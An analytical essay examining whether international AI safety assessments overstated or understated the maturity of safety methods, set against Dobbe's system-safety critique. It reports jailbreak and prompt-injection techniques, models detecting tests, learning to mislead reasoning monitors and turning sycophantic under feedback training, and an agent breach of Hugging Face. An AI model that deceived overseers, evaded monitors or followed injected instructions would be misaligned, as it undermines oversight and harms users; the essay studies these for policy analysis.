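# Did official AI assessments misstate how mature safety methods are?

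## The official assessments and what "maturity" means

Since 2024 two groups of experts have reviewed the scientific evidence on artificial intelligence for the world's governments. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that released its first report in July 2026. Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as large language models and the agents that developers build on them. The experts describe what these systems can do, what harm they might cause, and how well safety methods work. Safety methods are techniques for preventing, detecting or limiting harmful behaviour by an AI system. Critics have attacked the experts' judgements of these methods from opposite sides.

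### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley, including China and the United States, agreed to support an independent review of research on the most advanced AI models. On 2 November 2023, the summit's chair announced in the UK government statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* that Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. His team was asked only to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, not to make policy recommendations.

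Under the February 2024 rules for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording. Governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and advises the chair but does not write the text. People in the dispute who refer loosely to "the panel" may mean either the nominees or the writers.

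For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a writing team of more than 30, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers. The United States is not among the 29. Outside reviewers came from civil society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, and from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all develop the kind of model the report covers. The contributors held different views about AI. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, was in the writing group, and his frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Roel Dobbe, an informal reviewer, studies AI from the standpoint of system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property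 of a whole system, including its people and organisations, rather than of one component.

The UK government published the first, interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the work of 100 experts, followed on 29 January 2025 and was presented at the Paris summit in February. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that a yearly report was too slow and gives this as the reason for a shorter "Key Update", which appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management, which makes it relevant to the present question despite its short length.

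The International AI Safety Report (2026), the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It covers a narrower range of subjects than the 2025 edition. It focuses on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly to complement the new UN panel.

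### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for an annual summary report, thematic briefs where the panel thinks them necessary, and two co-chairs, one of them from a developed country, whom the members elect from among themselves.

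Appointing the members was more contentious. In February 2026 the assembly approved 40 people by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Newsday reported. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington says they come from academia, business, civil society, government and international organisations.

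The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. The maturity of safety methods is only one of its subjects, but a prominent one, because the panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

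Since July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has announced its first thematic brief, on the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, press release, 21 September 2026). There is no sign of a new edition or Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* since the February edition, which an October article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao still relied on (*AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, "Will AI run out of control and destroy humanity?").

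Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so he leads one series and helps to lead the other. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, also sat on the advisory panel of the first *International AI Safety Report*, according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*. Where the two series agree about a safety method, their agreement therefore counts for less than it would if they had nobody in common. The effect is limited, though, because the UN panel has 38 members besides its co-chairs and its findings need no approval from the UN.

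Both groups also start from the same difficulty, which Bengio and his co-writers call the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early on limited evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. An assessment of safety methods directly affects that choice, because waiting is less risky if the available methods are good.

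### The main families of safety method

Alignment training aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend and refuse harmful requests. In a common version, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Some developers replace part of the human judging with an AI that applies written principles. Because both methods train the model to raise its score, it may learn to do so in ways nobody intended, such as giving answers that sound right to the judge whether or not they are correct.

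Safeguards are protective measures in or around a model. Refusal training is one, so the term overlaps with alignment training. Filters are another. An input filter, usually a separate classifier, checks a user's request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Each estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and blocks it above some threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more students and doctors with honest questions. For agents, which act through software tools, developers add limits on permissions and closed computing environments called sandboxes.

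Developers often combine several imperfect safeguards so that the failure of one need not lead to harm, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose each of three filters misses one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in a thousand attempts. If the same attacks get past every filter, the combination misses one in ten, no better than a single filter. The benefit depends on the filters failing independently, and a determined attacker will look for attacks that get past all of them.

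Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from these numbers, such as whether the model is processing a true or false statement. They can also break the activations down into features that respond to recognisable topics, then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the model's output changes. Such tools might reveal deception that isn't apparent from the model's output. But a probe can detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and explaining one part of the computation leaves the rest unexplained.

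Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Testers may use a fixed set of questions, give the model long practical tasks, or deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). Monitoring checks the model once it is in use. Often a second model reads requests, actions and sometimes written reasoning, and flags suspicious cases for people to examine. Unlike the other families of methods, evaluation and monitoring supply information. A test improves safety only if someone acts on the result, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Evaluation awareness is a further problem for tests, specific to capable models. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently, which would make its good behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

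### Four claims in one word

Readers of the 2026 edition could reach very different conclusions about how mature these methods are. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls global frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature". A few pages later, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Both statements can be true, because companies can adopt frameworks that are still immature.

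A claim that a safety method is mature can mean any of the following. This section uses these distinctions to compare the reports with their critics, and they do not come from either series of reports.

1. The method works in research: in published experiments it does what its inventors want it to do.
2. Developers use it: companies apply it as a matter of routine to the models they release.
3. It holds up: it goes on working under real conditions, including against people who try to defeat it.
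4. It carries a quantified guarantee: someone can state how often it will fail at most, and under what conditions that limit applies.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Papers can establish that a method works in research, and company documents can establish that developers use it. Establishing whether it is reliable requires hostile testing by outsiders and an honest record of incidents. The claims also don't always become true in the order listed. A company may adopt a method because it is cheap and available, well before researchers have settled whether it works, so wide use is weak evidence of effectiveness.

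A safety method can hold up in testing without carrying a guarantee. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get forbidden instructions past a filter, and every attempt fails. By a standard rule of thumb, three divided by the number of attempts, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. But that limit applies only to independent attempts of the same kind as those in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who thinks of a new way to disguise the request, or the people who copy the trick once it is shared. To give a guarantee, the testers would need some argument about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

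A report on testing before release can be right about one of these claims and misleading about another. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers therefore do use such tests and act on the results. But the same list of developments includes the finding that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A minister who read only about the added safeguards might wrongly conclude that testing reliably catches dangerous models before the public gets them. In the 2025 cases, the tests gave a worrying or unclear result and the companies responded with caution. The problems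 with testing make reassuring results less trustworthy, and those are the results a government would most like to rely on.

A sentence can also mislead by making safety methods seem less effective than they are. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched its preliminary report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is hard to dispute, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that existing methods achieve little. A filter that stops most attacks reduces harm even if nobody can put a limit on the rest.

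One group of critics says that consensus drafting, industry input or a narrow technical framing made the safety methods look more promising than they are. The other says the reports were too pessimistic or gave speculation about future dangers more weight than the evidence justified.

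## What the reports said about safety methods

Most of the disputed sentences describe some progress and then a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) says in a single sentence that there has been progress in training models to function more safely, but that no current method can reliably prevent "even overtly unsafe outputs". Critics who find the reports too hopeful or too gloomy can each quote the part that supports their view.

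Most of the dispute is about ten judgements. The last column of the table shows which of the four claims about maturity each judgement relates to.

| Method | Judgement (exact words in quotation marks) | Where | Hedge | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" | Bengio, 2025 edition, executive summary | Opens with "There has been progress" | Holds up |
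| Resistance to malicious prompts | Prompt injections succeed less often, but skilled attackers still get through | *Second Key Update*, November 2025 | The two halves qualify each other | Holds up |
| Resistance to malicious prompts | "attackers still succeed at a high rate" | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition, section 3.3 | Follows credit to developers for progress | Holds up |
| Defence in depth | "layering them can offer much stronger protection against risks" | Bengio and colleagues, section 3.2 | "can"; current techniques "have flaws" | Holds up |
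| Safeguards on open-weight models | "fundamental limitations to how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded" | Bengio and colleagues, section 3.3 | None | Holds up |
| Interpretability | "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques" | Bengio and colleagues, section 3.3 | "currently"; follows a successful proof of concept | Works in research; developers use it |
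| Evaluation | "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk" | Bengio and colleagues, executive summary | "reliably" | Holds up |
| Control of autonomous agents | Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking | UN panel, *Preliminary Report*, July 2026 | Covers only reliable methods and highly autonomous systems | Holds up |
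| Quantified guarantees | "no practical technique to obtain even approximate guarantees yet" | Bengio, section 3.4.1 | "yet"; research continues | Guarantee |
| All safeguards, on future systems | "it remains hard to predict whether safeguards will protect" | Bengio and colleagues, introduction to chapter 3 | Follows a statement that systems are becoming more reliable | Holds up |

A minister is more likely to read the executive summary than the chapters, so its omissions matter. Some are probably due to length. The summary runs to ten pages in 2025 and only three in 2026.

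### Alignment training

The 2025 judgement on training appears twice, with one word changed from "outputs" in the executive summary to "actions" in the box of key information that opens section 3.4.1. The difference is small for a chatbot, which only produces text, but "actions" is the broader admission for an agent that can send emails or delete files. The box also calls current training methods "fundamentally limited", a phrase missing from the summary.

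The summary also makes a weaker claim than the box about human feedback. The summary says that training that relies on people's ratings "may inadvertently incentivise" models to mislead people on difficult questions, while the box says such methods "inadvertently cause" models to do so. Both passages present this as something the evidence suggests. In one of the studies behind the claim, researchers trained models to win human approval for their answers to especially hard questions. The models learned to make their mistakes harder to spot and did not become more accurate.

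According to the same summary, new training techniques that use AI to detect misleading behaviour "show promise". The chapter describes what seems to be the basis for this claim, and the evidence is limited. In one technique, a model debates itself over the right answer and a person judges the debate. Bengio reports that this had improved training only on a simple reading-comprehension task, with mixed results on others such as mathematics problems. Nobody had yet used such methods to train a general-purpose system.

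The 2026 report kept the main judgement but reworded it and dropped it from the executive summary. In section 3.3, Bengio and colleagues write that developers "still cannot fully prevent" systems from performing even well-known and overtly harmful actions, such as telling users how to commit crimes. Changing "reliably" to "fully" weakens the claim, because a method that stopped 99.9 per cent of these actions would be reliable by many standards but would not fully prevent them. The writers probably didn't mean to announce an improvement, since section 3.1 states that researchers "cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended". Still, someone who compared only the two parallel sentences could think that the methods had since become reliable.

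The 2026 chapter also covers the side effects of training models with human feedback, which its summary does not mention. A table in the chapter describes this training as an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour, but warns that optimising too much for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model simply praises it.

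### Resistance to malicious prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for instance by putting the request in Morse code. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them against its user's wishes.

The 2025 edition is inconsistent about whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The box at the head of section 3.4.1 says that a better understanding of models' internals has helped both attack and defence "without a clear winner", but the text that follows says that "the advantage remains with attackers", who need only moderate effort. The executive summary agrees with the text, saying that attackers can get round the safeguards with low to moderate effort.

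That summary omits two reassuring points. In one study that Bengio cites, a system blocked more than 95 per cent of attacks after a single example of the same kind, though this defence depends on somebody noticing the first attack. The chapter also acknowledges that it was unclear how widely people used jailbreaks to cause harm outside research, which is directly relevant to the charge that the reports gave speculation too much weight.

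In November 2025, the *Second Key Update* reported that the success rate of prompt injections was falling but that skilled attackers continued to succeed. Bengio and colleagues make both points again in the 2026 edition, with a chart of how often attacks succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The chart uses figures that AI developers reported. The success rate falls over the period, but the writers still call it "relatively high".

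The 2026 executive summary is milder than the chapter. The summary says that attacks have become more difficult, but that users can "still sometimes" obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The chapter says attackers succeed "at a high rate" and mentions a project that collected from the public more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

"Sometimes" and "at a high rate" can both be accurate, because an attack is much more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts than on any single attempt. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one of ten works is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An attacker can usually try again, so the success rate over several attempts is a better measure of how well a safeguard works. The summary does not indicate that rate. Its examples are also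 jailbreaks, whereas the only chart of the trend in section 3.3 is about prompt injection, and progress against one kind of attack may not carry over to the other.

### Defence in depth

Both editions favour combining safeguards. According to a heading in the 2026 summary, layering "offers more robust risk management". Bengio and colleagues compare this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections substantially although none always works. For AI, the layers can include measures outside the model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

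The passage defines defence in depth as layers of *independent* safeguards, but it gives no measurement of how often AI safeguards fail together. Vaccines and masks work by different mechanisms, whereas two filters trained on similar examples may well miss the same attacks.

The chapter also says that layering mainly helps with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. The 2026 summary omits this limitation. The 2025 summary mentions the costs and delays that layered defences can bring, but omits the statement in section 3.4.2 that scientists lacked "a thorough quantitative understanding" of how effective monitoring and intervention are in real-world settings.

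The reports therefore offer stronger evidence that developers use layered safeguards than that those safeguards work. The 2026 edition describes layered safeguards as "increasingly studied and deployed". The executive summary does acknowledge, in its paragraph on societal resilience, that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents".

### Safeguards on open-weight models

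Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Users can then run the model on their own computers, remove code that blocks harmful uses, or undo its refusal training by training it further on harmful examples. The 2026 summary says that developers can't recall these models and that other people can remove their safeguards more easily. Only section 3.3 makes the stronger judgement that there are "fundamental limitations" to protecting open-weight models.

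The summary also omits the chapter's most promising result. In section 3.4, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They add that OpenAI applied some tamper-resistance techniques to its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI reported that versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

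Neither result makes an open-weight model secure. Weak defences may still be weak after a tenfold improvement, and section 3.3 notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which retraining disabled the safeguards, and call the effectiveness of the new techniques against real attacks "uncertain". The summary omits both the encouraging result and the strongest warning, so its treatment of open-weight models does not clearly lean either way.

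The 2025 executive summary was one-sided in what it omitted. It does not mention machine unlearning, a technique some developers use to try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. Bengio reports in section 3.4.1 that current methods tend to suppress this knowledge without removing it. A model could then pass a test for dangerous capabilities and regain them later with a little more training.

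### Interpretability

The key findings at the front of the 2025 edition call techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited", then add that researchers are making some progress. The executive summary ends its section on risk management by mentioning that progress, but omits the warning in section 3.4.2 that current methods "can also produce misleading insights". A misleading explanation is a more serious problem than an incomplete one, because a developer who trusts it may stop looking for the fault.

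The 2026 summary covers the subject in only one clause, stating that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". It doesn't mention the method meant to solve this problem. In section 3.3, Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a language model's internal computation could help evaluators identify harmful behaviours. They add that Anthropic began in 2025 to examine its models' internals for signs that the models were aware of their situation, including of being tested. But such methods have had "little use to date in production systems", and experts disagree considerably about their promise.

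A table in the same section is more positive. It groups interpretability with mathematical verification and states that these tools enable evaluators to give higher-confidence assurances of safety. The second half of the sentence substantially qualifies this claim by adding that current methods rely on assumptions and are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". Quoting only the first half could make interpretability look like a working method of certification.

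### Evaluation

The summaries state the limits of testing about as plainly as the chapters do. The 2025 summary calls existing risk assessments "severely limited" because spot checks miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. The 2026 summary describes an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use, and includes the warning about models that recognise tests.

In chapter 1 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate how useful systems are in practice, because real tasks are messier. Their chapter on risk management deals more with dangers that tests miss. The summary's phrase "utility or risk" covers both problems, so sceptics about AI's abilities can cite the same sentence as people who fear that testing will miss a dangerous model.

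Section 3.1 illustrates the second worry with an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The summary leaves out this experiment and the chapter's observation that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

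The summary's larger omission is how little anyone knew about the effects of companies' risk management frameworks. It notes that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that such efforts remain largely voluntary. In section 3.2, however, the writers call the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain". External checks on compliance were still few, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments had found that companies fulfilled them unevenly.

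### Control of autonomous agents

The 2025 summary says that approaches to managing the risks of agents "are only beginning to be developed". The 2026 summary describes techniques that reduce the failure rates of AI systems, but not to the level required "in many high-stakes settings". The corresponding sentence in section 2.2.1 says slightly more strongly that none of the techniques can yet ensure the reliability that critical domains require. The word "many" in the summary implies that the techniques are already good enough in some high-stakes settings, which the chapter does not claim.

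The summary does not discuss the specific methods for controlling agents. In section 3.3, Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but a sandbox also stops the agent from doing work that requires access to the outside world. People can approve an agent's decisions, but they are often too slow and tend to trust the system too much. A monitor can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. However, if developers train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead the monitor.

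The UN panel judged that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. This sounds much more pessimistic than the 2026 edition, but the two are compatible, because sandboxing can work for a limited agent and fail for one that is better at finding ways out. Bengio and colleagues also state in their summary that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently. That claim is about the systems, whereas the UN panel was assessing the methods, and both could be correct if no one yet needed the missing methods. The dates also matter, because the 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025 and the UN panel reported seven months later.

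### Guarantees and more capable systems

The 2025 summary opens its section on risk management by saying that in many cases the best approaches still have "highly significant limitations" and offer no quantitative risk estimates or guarantees of the kind available in other safety-critical fields. Section 3.4.1 describes one way researchers hope to provide them. They would specify which outcomes are unacceptable, build a model of the world that predicts the consequences of each action, and have a verifier block any action that the model predicts would lead to one of those outcomes. A proof could then cover untested situations, provided the world model was accurate enough. Bengio describes such approaches as still theoretical.

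The 2026 executive summary does not mention the lack of guarantees, and the chapter's wording on it varies. The box that opens section 3.1 states that developers "cannot always" predict how new models will behave or provide quantifiable assurances that a system will not behave harmfully, which suggests that they sometimes can. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists "cannot yet" provide such assurances. Section 3.3 supports the main text, because it explains that mathematical proofs of safety do not scale to large models and assume that the conditions of use match those of the test. A reader who compared only the two summaries could conclude that the problem had eased, but the 2026 chapter gives no evidence of this. Of all the differences between summary and chapter, this one gives the most support to critics who think the reports made safety methods look too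 good.

The summary also omits the 2026 judgement about future systems and the encouraging statement before it. In the introduction to chapter 3, the writers state that general-purpose AI systems are on the whole "becoming more reliable, secure, and trustworthy". They then call it "hard to predict" whether safeguards will protect against risks from more capable systems, or against dangers nobody has thought of yet. This leaves open the possibility that the safeguards will be good enough.

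The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, which is harder to reconcile with that possibility. The web page with the warning gives no measure of how fast either is advancing. The warning is also about safeguards as a whole, so it does not show how mature any one of them is.

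## Objections that the reports made the methods look too promising

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief written for the Paris summit, is the fullest objection of this kind. It appeared on 5 February 2025, a week after the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and responds to that edition from the standpoint of system safety. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, calls the edition's main conclusions "quite comprehensive and informative" and repeats its judgements on the limits of current methods without disputing them.

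Dobbe thinks the report frames AI safety as a problem that calls for technical solutions and only partly acknowledges that it is more than that. He thinks stronger methods of the same kind would leave much of the problem unsolved, but a minister who reads that the methods are still weak may conclude that researchers need to strengthen them.

### Dobbe's argument

Dobbe does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

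1. Safety is a property of a whole system, which includes people, rules and organisations as well as software.
2. The methods in the report work mainly on models, and what they improve is the reliability of the models' outputs.
3. Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A system can do harm although every component works perfectly, and it can be safe although some components often fail.
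4. Better technical methods therefore cannot by themselves deliver safe general-purpose AI.

He takes the core of this from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety whose textbooks draw on decades of experience with software in dangerous settings. In this tradition, a component is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers intended, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on how it interacts with everything around it.

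Dobbe gives an example for each half of the third step. Facial recognition has become more accurate and reliable, but that also helps people with malicious intent single out their victims more dependably. In the opposite case, AI weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a wrong forecast is usually costly rather than dangerous.

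### Safety as a property of whole systems

Bengio does not reject the first premise. In Section 3.1 of the 2025 edition, he calls a system safety approach "helpful" for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. He defines it as the use of engineering and management principles to identify and control hazards throughout a system's life, and he includes organisational structures and human factors. He adds that accidents can have more complex causes than the failure of a component. He also makes a version of Dobbe's complaint when he says that current tests focus largely on the model and pay little attention to who will use it and for what.

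The definitions elsewhere in the edition are narrower. Dobbe points out that the glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters, and defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He also finds it surprising that the glossary has no entry for "AI system". The introduction does define that term, but doesn't list people or procedures among the components. Its example is the ChatGPT app, which runs on the model GPT-4. Anyone who defines a system this way will tend to overlook remedies outside the software, such as staff training, work protocols or a ban on certain uses.

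Dobbe also believes that nobody can judge a model on its own, which is less clear. He argues that without a context of use, "we cannot make any claims on safety". Engineers who design a safety-critical system begin with the accidents it must avoid and work down to what each part has to do. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this in the same way, because other people will build the model into systems the developer has never heard of.

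In *We have no science of safe AI*, a paper for the International Center for Future Generations, Janků, Reddel and colleagues start from the same difficulty and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that the safety standard for a model should depend on its capabilities, even if nobody deploys it or people use it only for harmless tasks. They compare it to a drone built to take family photographs but able to carry a heavy payload, which they think needs as much scrutiny as a military drone.

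Their position is the more convincing one for some dangers. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in almost any setting, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the rest of the system. Testers can therefore show that a model is dangerous without knowing where people will use it, but Dobbe is right that they can't show it is safe without that knowledge. His premise limits how much tests of a model can reassure a government, but it doesn't make the tests pointless.

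### What the report's methods are for

The second premise is only partly true of the 2025 edition. Refusal training and output filters aim at what the model produces, and the chapter on safety methods is titled "Technical approaches to risk management". But the chapter also has a table of management practices that includes whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the "three lines of defence", which separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit it. Bengio writes that risk management requires commitment from an organisation's leaders and incentives that support it, and that the scientific community cannot manage the risks alone.

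This material is a fairly small part of the chapter. Most of it is in Section 3.1, which takes up 11 of the chapter's 57 pages, and a section on societal challenges such as competition between companies takes up another five. The sections on testing, training, monitoring and privacy techniques fill 33 pages.

Dobbe acknowledges that the report discusses competitive pressure and the gap between what companies know and what governments know. His more specific complaint is that the need for system safety appears at the top of the third chapter but not in the "executive summary and recommendations". The report makes no recommendations, but he is right that the summary never names system safety. The summary does cover competitive pressure, and it says that layers of defence that include human oversight improve safety.

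The key findings at the front of the edition support his charge better than the omission he mentions does. Bengio lists six questions there on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help. The last two are how general-purpose AI models work internally and how developers can design such AI "to behave reliably". Two others are about policy, namely thresholds for action and policymakers' access to information. None is about how a hospital or a bank should organise its work around a model that will sometimes be wrong.

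The chapter's structure also fits Dobbe's description. Under technical challenges, Bengio lists the problem that a system has too many possible uses to be tested in every relevant context. He deals with competition and corporate power separately, under societal challenges. Dobbe objects to this kind of division because accidents often come from the interaction between technical and societal problems. For example, a company in a hurry may release a model for uses that nobody has tested.

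Dobbe's reading of the report's best-known sentence is less persuasive. He takes Bengio's statement that no method can "reliably prevent" unsafe outputs or actions as evidence of a focus on reliability instead of safety. But "reliably" here describes how dependably a method prevents harm. Engineers who began with the whole system might well decide that the model must never explain how to make a nerve agent. They would then want to know how reliably anyone could enforce that rule, so the sentence would be just as useful to them.

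### Reliability and safety

The report also supports the first half of the third premise, that reliability is not sufficient. The techniques that Bengio borrows from other industries include "safety of the intended function", which car makers use. It covers cases in which a system operates correctly but still poses a risk because of circumstances its designers did not foresee.

In Dobbe's facial recognition example, the person with malicious intent may be the one who runs the system. Refusal training and filters usually help a well-meaning operator restrain a badly behaved user. They offer much less protection against a malicious operator, because one who controls the software can switch them off or never install them. The example involves a single-purpose system, but a government could use a general-purpose model against its critics in a similar way.

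The weather example shows that reliability is not always necessary, but it depends on three conditions: the error becomes visible in time, an independent measurement exposes it, and a trained person has the authority to respond. Many uses of general-purpose AI lack at least one of these. Someone with no medical training who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine may have no way to notice a wrong answer, and an agent can delete files before its user has read what it plans to do. Dobbe himself says that unreliable outputs are tolerable as long as the broader system prevents them from causing harm. Where nobody can build such a system, the model's reliability matters a great deal.

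He also says that reliability and safety can conflict, though he does not explain how this would happen with AI. One way is through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's results without enough scrutiny, which Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlights among the concerns in the 2026 edition. Suppose an airline's forecasts are wrong on one flight in 20, and crews fail to catch one wrong forecast in 1,000. An uncorrected error then affects one flight in 20,000. The airline buys a better model that is wrong on only one flight in 200, but the crews come to rely on it and now miss one error in 50. Uncorrected errors now affect one flight in 10,000, twice the earlier rate, even though the model is ten times more reliable.

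The figures are invented, and better forecasts may well make flying safer in practice. The example shows only that a government can't tell from an improvement in the model how much safety changes, or even whether it rises or falls.

### What follows for general-purpose AI

Dobbe's conclusion follows from his premises, largely because it is modest. He concludes that technical methods cannot deliver safety *by themselves*, and the 2025 edition never claims that they can. Even if a filter worked in research, was in routine use, withstood attackers and carried a quantified guarantee, Dobbe could still say that it is only one component. Because his objection applies however good the filter is, it doesn't show that the report judged any particular method too generously.

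Dobbe also makes a much stronger claim, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Asked whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes". He bases this on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so its designers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong they patch it, often because competition leaves no time to redesign the whole system. Eventually nobody understands what the software should or should not do.

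Dobbe considers large language models the extreme case because even their developers can't explain how they work. Companies then build products on top of them, which further separates the people who make the software from the doctors or engineers who understand the setting where people will use it. He concludes that people should either arrange their work so that unsafe outputs do no harm or reconsider using the model. In many safety-critical settings he would prefer a simpler system built for the task.

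That is sensible advice for a hospital that wants software to control an infusion pump. It is less useful for the many uses of general-purpose AI that are not safety-critical in the usual sense, or for a model that is already available to anyone who wants to misuse it. There is also little evidence that system safety works for general-purpose AI. It earned its reputation in fields such as aviation, road traffic and medical devices, and Dobbe's brief contains no example of a general-purpose AI system that it has made safe. Bengio says that most of the risk management practices in section 3.1, many of which are organisational, "are not yet validated, standardised, or widely used". By the standards that the critics apply to filters and training, system safety for general-purpose AI is immature too.

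*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related argument from the history of sociotechnical disasters. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a classifier sorts cases.) It gives organisations more specific suggestions than Dobbe does, including senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual sceptics, critical reviews after accidents and near misses, and processes that outsiders can trace. The paper is addressed to AI researchers and practitioners, and claims only that such measures can improve safety, not that they can solve it.

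Dobbe's approach has gained some ground in official work since he wrote. He informally reviewed the 2026 edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, with whom he had written a paper on hazard analysis for AI systems, co-wrote it with Bengio and others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, has a separate section on system safety assessment. However, that section fits on one page, while the one on designing and building AI systems runs to about seven.

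### Critics of particular methods

No known critic argues that any of the ten disputed judgements is too generous to the method concerned, and that includes alignment researchers, campaign groups and the reports' own contributors. Such a criticism may well exist, but the harshest critics of the methods either cite the official reports as evidence or criticise the companies.

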